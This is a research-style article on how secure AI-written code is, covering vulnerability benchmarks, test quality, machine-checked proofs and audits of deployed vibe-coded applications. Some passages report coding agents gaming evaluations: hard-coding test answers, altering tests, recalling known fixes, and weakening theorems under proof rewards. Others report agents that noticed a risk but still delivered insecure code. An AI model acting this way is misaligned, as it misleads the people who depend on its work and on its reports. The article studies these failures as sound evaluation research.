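Six agents with models from 2026 wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Their joint rates were between 16.4% and 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Joint rates did not fall when the agent had to write more of the project, and for some models they rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that code around a gap invites the agent to reproduce the original, vulnerable design. The type of weakness made a large difference:

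| Type of weakness | Joint rate, all six agents |
| --- | --- |
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Requests to addresses the attacker chooses | 2.4% |
| Disclosure of private information | 0.7% |

A careful programmer checks an array index without being told to, but the code alone often does not show which data a response may reveal or which addresses a server may contact. The specifications did not provide these rules either. Farinha distinguishes models that cannot implement a protection from models that lack the information that it is required. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that both occur. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by one percentage point. The added sentence hardly helped with private information or requests to other servers.

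These rates do not describe ordinary code, because every task comes from a place where developers once left a vulnerability. The selection from public vulnerabilities also favoured complicated fixes in large projects. An agent writing a typical function will have fewer chances to go wrong.

SusVibes, the benchmark Compagna used, also draws on past security fixes, in Python projects. Here the agent receives a general instruction to follow security best practices. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest scores in September 2026, with working code for 87.2% of the tasks and a joint rate of 37.4%.

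### Tests that are too weak or too strict

The tests for `get` accepted a faulty program because they were incomplete. Published benchmarks can have the same problem. Jeong and colleagues cite EvalPlus, a project that added many tests to existing exercises. Measured pass rates then fell because the new tests caught wrong programs that the old ones had accepted.

Some tests accept wrong programs because they don't check behaviour at all. Wu and colleagues took most of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection, and their security experts found that many of its tests searched the program's text, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass if it contained the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests. The team then checked each task by pasting the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which changes the text but not the behaviour. They kept the task only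 if this program still failed the tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports in Python projects, was long the standard measure of coding agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could lower a model's score. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, which could raise it.

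Strict tests are a particular problem for secure code, because a secure program often refuses inputs that a careless one accepts. Farinha gave models a list of security requirements along with each task. On 59 short Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, the share of programs that passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the share that passed all functional tests fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that passed both sets of tests rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, though with so few tasks this increase could be chance.

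In 23 tasks, the program passed all security tests only when the model had the requirements, and 17 of these programs failed a functional test. Farinha traced the failures case by case:

| Cause | Programs |
| --- | --- |
| The program enforced a security rule that the test did not expect | 7 |
| The test checked a detail that the task never mentioned | 4 |
| The test environment did not run the code properly | 4 |
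| The program was wrong | 2 |

The BaxBench runs had similar conflicts. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used `pass1`. Another rejected login requests with unexpected fields, and the test sent one. Farinha later replaced such values with ones that follow published standards and reran the agent's programs for one framework. The number of working and secure programs rose from 16 to 20 with the requirements and stayed at 17 without them. Replacing a few test values therefore reversed which method looked better, but the difference is too small to be reliable. Farinha also wrote the requirements, judged the causes alone and chose the new values after seeing the results.

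DualGauge also produced false passes because it uses a language model to judge whether each test succeeded. In two tasks, the program did not run properly, but the model marked every security test as passed based on the code.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A program can be written to pass its tests without solving the problem. The function `get` could hard-code the expected answers for the four tested indexes. It would pass every test, and if the tests were also the training reward, it would earn the same reward as a correct function. An agent with access to the project may also be able to change the tests or look up the original solution.

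Compagna measured how much known solutions inflate security scores. Three Claude models worked on the same SusVibes tasks in the same agent program, though in slightly different versions. A solution counted as cheating if the agent had recovered the known fix from the project's history, the web, a leftover copy or its own training data. Automatic signals flagged suspicious cases, and a language model decided them:

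| Model | Confirmed cheats | Joint rate with memorized fixes | Joint rate without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 17 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Opus 5 | 38 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.0 | 40 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Opus 5 would have come first if memorized fixes had counted. Counting them would overstate how well a model will do on a new project, where it has no fix to remember. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's "cheating" was recall from training, and the word is harsh for that, because a model that remembers a secure solution does write secure code.

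The benchmark uses some of its faulty tests to detect possible cheating. A few security tests require details of the original fix that hardly anyone would guess. Compagna excludes these tasks from the score, but if an agent passes one, its method deserves inspection. Such checks need continued updating. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning*, an earlier post from the company that runs this leaderboard, reports that cheating and scoring errors had inflated some security scores, and that its previous checks had missed part of the cheating.

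### When an attack finds nothing

Livshits argues that even if the tests are sound and the agent is honest, the failure of every exploit is weak evidence of safety, because a search that finds no flaw has often just failed to reach one. Serious vulnerabilities tend to lie on paths that a program rarely takes, such as the handling of an unusual error or a brief overlap between two operations under heavy load. A defender has a limited testing budget and must not damage the running system, while an attacker can concentrate on one target and learn from crashes, log entries and response times.

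The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search is. Suppose half of all programs of some kind have a serious flaw. If a search finds existing flaws 30% of the time, a program that survives it still has a 41% chance of being flawed. If the search finds 90% of flaws, that chance falls to 9%. Benchmarks with known vulnerabilities can estimate these detection rates, but only for similar flaws. Even a search by experts can miss exploitable flaws, as von Arx and colleagues' generated exploits show.

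Passing random tests can give a limited statistical guarantee. If a program failed on 0.5% of random inputs, it would pass 600 independent random tests less than 5% of the time. After 600 passes, one can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below 0.5%. The function `get` would meet this standard with random indexes because it fails on only one index in four billion, but an attacker would choose that index.

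Jeong and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to a code generator as a whole. Their method, selective generation, lets a system answer "I don't know" and limits the error rate among the tasks that it does answer. It works as follows:

1. Collect programming tasks with reference solutions and use a fuzzer to turn each solution into tests.
2. Let the model write a program for each task. Count the program as correct if its test results show with high confidence that it would pass at least a share $1-\alpha$ of all tests the fuzzer could generate.
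3. Give each program a confidence score, such as the average log-probability of its tokens.
4. Find the lowest score threshold at which a statistical upper limit on the error rate stays within a target $\varepsilon$.

On new tasks, the system returns only programs that score above the threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate among the returned programs is then at most $\varepsilon$. Jeong and colleagues usually set $\varepsilon$ to 30% and $\delta$ to 10%.

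For example, suppose there are 1,000 tasks for setting the threshold, and 200 programs score above a candidate value. If 40 of the 200 are wrong, the observed error rate is 20%. The upper limit is about 27%, which allows for chance and for trying up to ten thresholds. Adding 5 points for programs that the tests may have misjudged gives 32%, which exceeds the target, so the threshold has to rise. With 30 wrong programs, the total would be about 27%, and the threshold would be acceptable.

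Some of the results, averaged over random divisions of the tasks, were:

| Model and tasks | Target | Errors if it always answers | Errors among answers | Tasks answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MBPP | 25% | 49.1% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

On APPS, the system halved the error rate but declined two tasks out of three. On Mercury, the model already met the target, so there was little reason to decline anything. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment, the confidence score included results from additional tests, which a user would also need. If a model's confidence is a poor predictor of whether its programs work, the method may not reach the target, as with CodeLlama 13B. The method then reports the lowest limit it can guarantee.

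The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks that set the threshold, and all tasks are independent of each other.
- The reference solutions are right, because the tests take their expected outputs from them.
- "Correct" means passing a set share of the generated tests. The usual value of $\alpha$ was 0.35, so a program could fail up to 35% of them and still count as correct.
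- The limit applies to the average over all answered tasks and gives no assurance about any particular program.

A company could use such a limit, preferably with a much smaller $\alpha$, to decide how far to trust a coding assistant with routine work. Livshits's objection still applies, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random. Version A of the unsubscribe function deletes the right row for nearly every address a fuzzer would produce, so it would count as correct even with a very small $\alpha$, but an attacker needs only one input that makes it delete every row.

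## Machine-checked proofs of generated code

A proof, unlike a test, treats the input as an unknown and uses logic to show that the program meets its specification for every possible value.

### A contract for one function

Specifications for single functions usually take the form of a contract. The caller must guarantee the precondition, and in return the function must guarantee the postcondition. Here is a contract for `get`, the function that returns an array element or −1, in ACSL, a specification language for C:

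```c
/*@ requires size >= 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. size - 1));
    ensures 0 <= i < size ==> \result == a[i];
    ensures !(0 <= i < size) ==> \result == -1; */
int get(const int *a, int size, int i) {
    if (i >= 0 && i < size) return a[i];
    return -1;
}
```

The precondition (`requires`) is that the array has `size` readable elements. It places no limit on the index `i`. The two postconditions (`ensures`) cover indexes inside and outside the array.

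A verification tool turns the program and its contract into proof obligations, including one for each memory access. For example, a read of `a[i]` must satisfy `0 <= i < size`. The tool passes each obligation to a solver, the kind of program that AGDecode runs inside the decoder. The solver looks for values that fit everything known at that point in the program but violate the obligation. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds for all inputs.

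| Check before `a[i]` | Known about `i` there | Does `0 <= i < size` follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `i >= 0 && i < size` | at least 0, below `size` | yes |
| `i >= 0 && i <= size` | at least 0, at most `size` | no, `i` can equal `size` |
| none | nothing | no, `i` can be −1 |

The middle row shows the faulty version that passed all four of its tests. A fuzzer must try index 5 to expose the fault, while the solver can derive that index from the condition alone. Without any check, the second postcondition also fails, because the function no longer returns −1 for a bad index.

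One could also remove the check and add `0 <= i < size` to the precondition. The proof then succeeds, and every caller has to prove that its index is in range. This is sensible if the tool also verifies the callers. If the index comes straight from a web request and no proof covers the code in between, the attack still works.

Loops need something extra, because the tool does not know how many rounds they will run. This function should return the leftmost position of `k` in an array, or −1 if `k` does not occur:

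```c
int find(const int *a, int n, int k) {
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
        if (a[j] == k) return j;
    return -1;
}
```

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every round. Here it is "none of the first `j` elements equals `k`". The tool checks that

1. the invariant holds before the first round, when `j` is 0 and there are no elements to consider;
2. each round preserves it, since the loop continues only if `a[j]` differs from `k`;
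3. it implies the postcondition when the function returns, either because `a[j]` is the first match or because `j` has reached `n` without one.

This is a proof by induction, so it covers arrays of every length. To show that the loop ends, the tool also needs a quantity that decreases with each iteration and cannot fall below zero, such as `n - j`.

Finding invariants takes skill. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, leaves much of the proving to a solver. But Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users often still have to supply invariants and other hints, which most developers never learned to write. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

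### Why an untrusted model can write the proof

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that settles every such question, but checking a finished proof is routine because each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a small program called the kernel checks the proof, so whatever produced it does not have to be reliable. If a language model writes an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best applications of language models for this reason. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, rely on a solver's result instead of sending a proof to a kernel, so their users have to trust a larger program.

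Proof checking is sound but not complete, because a correct program fails the check if it has no proof. The model can then revise the program or the proof.

A system that accepts proofs from a model, however, must forbid Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and Dafny's `assume`, a statement that the verifier accepts without proof. It must also prevent the model from changing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. Even the kernel may have bugs. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a model might have exploited such a bug, and a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate the proofs.

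### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which tests whether models can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps that must be written out in Lean, which probably explains part of the gap, but the tasks also differed between languages. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

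These numbers are more than a year old, and current models very likely do better. The clearest sign is the size of the programs that models verified in autumn 2026.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The usual point of comparison is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proof established functional correctness, meaning that the code behaves exactly as specified on every input. Experts have since extended it, and in August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors prevents applications from learning information without authorization.

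In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has small test programs that feed an input into the library, and the project turned the expected outcomes of these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the details:

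- The proofs cover 239 entry points, compiled as single-threaded static binaries for RISC-V processors.
- For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- The result holds within a model of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed memory budget.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of Rocq proofs in a few weeks, and that Rocq's kernel checked them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code.

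The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is uneven because the seL4 proof covers what the code computes, while the library proofs mostly show the absence of crashes and memory errors. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file could satisfy its theorem if it exited normally and no assertion in the test caught the mistake. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the test program uses, and only in the way it uses them.

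*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second project, which proved much richer properties of a single product, encryption code from the messaging service Signal. One of the theorems concerns forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if a key leaks later. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that humans reviewed every specification and that the project took four weeks. As a test, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved the buggy version insecure.

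Both projects worked on existing libraries rather than model-generated programs. A proof does not depend on who wrote the code, so the same method applies to generated programs. These may even be easier to verify, because a model can switch to a simpler design when the first one is hard to prove correct.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

A specification for the unsubscribe function might require that, after the call, the visitor's own row with the submitted address is gone. Version B satisfies this, but so does version E, which also deletes other people's rows. Adding a second clause, that no other row has changed, rules out E. Version A fails the first clause because an address with an apostrophe, such as `o'brien@example.com`, breaks its query. A proof attempt would therefore expose A's faulty query even if nobody had thought of SQL injection, but it would expose E only if somebody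 had thought of the second clause.

A specification can also be vacuous. If the precondition of `get` required `size` to be both positive and negative, every program would satisfy the contract, since no call could meet the precondition. Tolmach and Klaus take a less obvious case from a paper on translating mathematics into Lean. A model received the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable.

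Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how often models get specifications right. They took 581 problems from the programming site Codeforces and asked agents to write the preconditions and postconditions for Verus. Then they ran these as code on known inputs and outputs, including "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Their illustration is the leftmost-position task, this time for a sorted array:

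| Mistake in the specification | Case that exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| Requires each element to be larger than the last | Rejects the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Does not require a sorted array | Accepts 3, 2, 3 |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | Rejects the correct answer when 24 is absent |
| Allows any position of `k`, not only the leftmost | Accepts position 3 for 20, though the leftmost is 1 |

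Allowing any position lets a wrong program pass. Requiring the elements to be strictly increasing does too, but this is harder to notice. A program that fails on repeated elements can still pass because the precondition excludes them. The other two mistakes mainly make correct programs fail.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models reached 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models at most 25.5%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. The true rates may be lower, since measured success kept falling as Agarwal and colleagues added tests. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

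An evaluation that checks only whether a contract rules out wrong outputs can accidentally reward an overly narrow precondition, because excluding the input altogether counts as a success. *VerusEval* (2026) therefore gives credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the precondition admits the input.

A faulty program can also lead a model to write a faulty specification for it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for an ACSL specification. Their benchmark has 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones, all originally written by human contestants. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied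 the program's faulty behaviour into it. For `get`, the model would copy the bug by writing a postcondition requiring the function to return an element whenever `i <= size`.

Even a rigorous verifier adds little if the model has written the specification to match the bug. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the code, which did not fully solve the problem. Generating and checking formal specifications was still worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than HoarePrompt, which reasons about program states in ordinary English without proving anything.

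### What the proof takes for granted

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, so somebody has to check that the model matches the code that runs. If a language model translates the source code into a formal language, it may omit an error path, and a proof checker won't detect the omission. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which Claude had to model the database etcd, which uses an algorithm called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the Raft paper's specification, which had little to do with etcd's code. Across frontier models, such specifications scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

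One remedy is to test the formal copy against the original. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite functions of the standard Python interpreter in Lean. They compared each copy with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Testing cannot establish that a copy matches the original on every input, so the link between the two is weaker than the proofs built on it.

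The library and Signal projects avoid this step by reasoning about the compiled machine code, which also removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, makes the same argument for a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. These proofs still depend on an accurate description of the processor and the operating system. Keles considers this trusted part "still huge" and notes that even extensively peer-reviewed verified systems have had bugs.

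Some attacks use effects that the proof's model of execution leaves out. Suppose a function compares a submitted password with the right one and stops at the first character that differs. It returns the correct answer for every input, so it can be proved functionally correct. But it takes slightly longer when more leading characters match, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can guess the password one character at a time. A proof can rule out this attack only if its model includes time, or at least the sequence of steps.

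The Signal proof leaves out such side channels, along with key generation, group chats and the mobile apps. It assumes that the cryptographic building blocks are secure. It covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

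### Specifications that nobody reads

The Signal team reviewed every specification. Livshits doubts that developers used to clicking "accept all changes" would do the same, but gives no measurements. If they approve a specification without reading it, a proof that the code meets it doesn't establish that the code does what they intended.

Careful reading may not be enough either. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether sets of rules written in a formal logic would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They did better on valid rules than on invalid ones because they tended to approve, a dangerous bias in a reviewer. The rules described movement in a game, so the result may not apply to contracts for programs.

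A more readable specification could help. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for checking generated programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. Astrogator represents the user's request as a formal query that reads much like English, such as `install numpy`, which the user can confirm. A hand-made knowledge base fills in details, such as the package's name on Debian, `python3-numpy`. The system then works out which changes the query and the generated program would each make to a computer, and accepts the program if the changes match.

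Six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 small tasks. Tests on virtual machines served as the standard of correctness:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Many of the programs that Astrogator wrongly rejected used an equivalent form that its knowledge base did not list. For example, it accepted the line `LC_ALL=C` but rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect. Of the 70 programs it wrongly accepted, 61 would have met the query under extra assumptions about the computer, but those assumptions did not hold on the test machines. Seven of the other nine could do something harmful or unwanted that the query did not mention.

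Of the 347 programs that Astrogator accepted, 70, or 20%, failed the tests. This share is high partly because the models were weak and wrote few correct programs. If nine in ten programs were correct and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 1% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

Councilman and colleagues wrote all the queries themselves, so the experiment does not answer Livshits's objection. It measures how well the verifier checks a program against a correct query, not whether a hurried user would notice an incorrect one. Livshits also points out that a developer has to decide what to do with each program that fails verification without being clearly wrong.

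The library project needed much less reading per program, because "exits normally on every input" is a sensible requirement for almost any library. Experts can review such a property once and apply it to thousands of programs. The rule that version E breaks is specific to the website, so someone has to write it down and check that the formal version matches it.

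## Flaws found in AI-written code in use

In February 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no rules limiting which database rows each user could read. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that this exposed 1.5 million access tokens and about 4.75 million records. Moltbook's creator had said publicly that they had written none of the code themselves. Like version E of the unsubscribe function, the application worked, but it let people access data that was not theirs.

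How much token-level constraints could help in practice depends on which flaws are most common in AI-written software. A list of forbidden phrases could stop many unsafe function calls, but it will do little about missing permission checks.

### Two hundred deployed applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most thorough field study so far. In vibe coding, a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by the agents Claude Code and Lovable, such as a line naming the agent in the description of a commit (a saved change). They kept an application only if an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. Of the web applications, 984 were online, and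 the researchers audited a random sample of 200.

AI agents produced four security reports on each application. After removing duplicates and false alarms, two of the researchers read the code behind each remaining report and checked on the live website whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. They confirmed 1,186 flaws across 182 of the 200 applications, and 66% of the flaws were of high or critical severity. Two outside experts then reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found no additional flaws.

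### What it takes to see a flaw

*ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a system for detecting missing permission checks. It points out that one definition of injection works for a whole programming language, but every application needs its own definition of broken access control.

Deng and colleagues' categories fit roughly into three groups:

| What one has to look at | Example | Categories | Share of flaws |
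| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A local pattern | An outdated encryption function | Cryptography, configuration, software components, error handling | 28% |
| The flow of data | A visitor's text in a database query | Injection | 17% |
| The application's rules | Who may delete which row | Access control, authentication, insecure design | 49% |

The remaining 6% concern logging and data integrity. The boundaries are debatable because some authentication failures, such as a password written into the code, are local patterns. Even if all of them moved to the first row, the last row would still contain 34% of the flaws.

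A grammar mask would have stopped none of these flaws, because an application can run only if its code parses. Type rules would have stopped a few. For example, one application tried to encrypt its secrets with `crypto.createCipherGCM`, which does not exist, and its error handling hid the failure. A type checker would have rejected the unknown name. Deng and colleagues attribute only 13 flaws, or 1.1%, to invented technical facts of any kind.

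Phrase rules could address many of the flaws in the first row, and a grammar that allows only parameterized queries could prevent SQL injection. They help much less with the flaws in the last row. In one application, the agent wrote a check called `validateApiKey` and applied it to a new group of web addresses, but not to 11 older ones. A rule requiring the phrase `validateApiKey` would have accepted this program. The most common cause, behind 55.5% of all flaws, was that the user's request didn't mention a security requirement, such as checking permissions on the server.

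### Other counts and their problems

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the types of flaws. It examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Among the weakness types with the highest share of AI-written code, about 63% concerned input checking and encoding, 21% concerned risky functions and code quality, and only 10% concerned access control. If this is right, local rules and data-flow analysis could prevent most of the flaws typical of AI-written code.

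The main weakness of the study by Wang and colleagues is how it identifies AI-written code. Their classifier guesses from the code whether an AI wrote it. On their benchmark, it was right 72% of the time and mistook about 29% of the human-written files for AI output. They attributed less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI in every language they examined, so a collection without any AI-written code could have produced a similar share. The classifier also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, which is implausible because ChatGPT wasn't released until November of that year.

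Explicit traces give fewer false matches but miss a lot of code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 security advisories by 24 March 2026 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. Tracing a flaw to its author usually starts from the fix, and only 24% of these advisories included a fix. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that even with a fix, it is hard for automatic tools to find the change that introduced the flaw.

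In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab calls the count a lower bound and estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher. The AI assistant OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI are gone. The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Wider use of AI tools could explain this rise even if the code had not become less secure.

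The ten latest cases on the tracker's page include flaws of all three kinds:

- Three break the application's own rules. In one of them, OpenClaw recognized approved users by their display names, which an attacker can change.
- Four let untrusted text, file paths, links or addresses reach a dangerous operation.
- One is a configuration error.
- The other two are a compressed file that exhausts the memory and a physical attack on a cryptographic library.

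Half of the ten come from OpenClaw, so they are not a representative sample.

The flaw rate can also depend on whether a study counts files or applications. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 public files that credit an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and detected no known type of weakness in 87.9% of them. This is compatible with flaws in 91% of applications. A typical application in Deng and colleagues' collection has about 100 files, and the audited ones averaged six flaws, so most files had none. Schreiber and Tippe's sample also contains many files that the AI tools had only helped to document.

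These findings don't show that people would have written safer code. Deng and colleagues had no comparable group of human-written applications. Wang and colleagues found almost the same median severity for flaws in AI-written code (7.0 out of 10) and human-written code (7.1), but the comparison relies on their classifier. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that supposedly human-written collections now contain AI-written code, so a clean comparison is becoming harder.

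### Scanners and a human attacker on the same programs

Part of the disagreement comes from how flaws are detected. Khan (2026), in *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, applied three detection methods to the same 75 web backends, which GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for tasks such as user roles, file uploads and payments. These programs were written for testing and never went into use.

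The static analysers Bandit and Semgrep flagged 61 of the 75. After Khan removed false alarms, 107 findings remained, and 90 of them fit three local patterns: passwords or keys in the code, servers that listen on every network address, and rules that let too many other websites send requests. A fuzzer then sent malformed requests to the running programs, and the most common result was a crash.

Khan also attacked 30 of the backends by hand, choosing the three best and three worst for each task according to the earlier scans. Of these, 22 had flaws, including some that the scanners had passed without a warning:

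- **Broken authorization.** Some programs by DeepSeek let users reach other users' data.
- **Request forgery.** When the task was to "trigger a callback", a program by DeepSeek sent requests to any address the user supplied, including the server's own database.
- **Double payment.** A program by GPT-5.2 checked whether an order was already paid, but two simultaneous requests could both pass the check.
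- **Mass assignment.** Programs by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek let new users make themselves administrators.

The last flaw shows what a type check can miss. Simplified and with other names, the code looks like this:

```python
class Account(BaseModel):
    name: str
    role: Role          # "member" or "admin"

class SignUp(Account):  # what a new visitor submits
    password: str
```

`SignUp` inherits the field `role` from `Account`. If a visitor submits `"admin"` as the role, the validation library accepts it because it matches the declared type. Removing the field from `SignUp` fixes this, but both versions are well typed, and only someone who knows that visitors must not choose their own role can tell which is right.

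Three of Gemini's programs failed to start because of a syntax error, which a grammar mask would have helped with. All 25 of DeepSeek's programs started, yet they had the most findings under every method. Khan worked alone and did not choose the 30 backends at random, so the 73% failure rate does not apply to all 75, but the contrast between the methods does not depend on that rate.

### Comments that admit the flaw

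Laboratory studies with short tasks find many more local patterns. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), seven AI tools each wrote Python code for 81 prompts, each designed to invite a particular weakness. CodeQL found some of the 995 flaws in the 567 programs, and GPT-4o found the rest. About a quarter of the flaws were the setting `debug=True`, which can let an attacker run code on a web server.

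A rule that forbids certain phrases can keep debug mode from being turned on. Amazon may have used such a rule, since none of the programs written by its tool CodeWhisperer turned on debug mode. CodeWhisperer also had the fewest flaws overall, but 73% of its programs still had at least one, compared with 85% to 90% for the other tools. Other phrase rules would have had no effect. For example, no program used `yaml.load`, which Fu and colleagues had put on their list of forbidden phrases.

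Only 16 of the 995 flaws were missing authentication checks. This low number is weak evidence about complete applications, because the prompts didn't describe a larger program and so left few rules to break. The tools, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also old by now.

Some of the programs contained comments noting their flaws. One read "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!", and others advised the developer to turn off debug mode before release. Deng and colleagues found similar comments in applications that were already online. One login function had a note to add the password check later. Without that check, it let in anyone who entered a registered email address.

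To test whether newer models would repeat such mistakes, they took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again. With GPT-5.6-Terra and a short prompt, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better, at 26.2%. Asking for code "ready for production" reduced the rate to 11.0%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions too literally.

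Across all the settings, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of these, the agent had identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. Nothing forces an agent to act on a risk it has identified, so Deng and colleagues recommend preventing it from finishing the task until that risk is resolved.

### Twice the output without more reverts

A study of professional developers seems more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly.

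He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that reverts miss many defects and incidents. The evidence is reasonable for mistakes that disrupt people's work, because if a change breaks the payment page, somebody notices within hours and may undo it.

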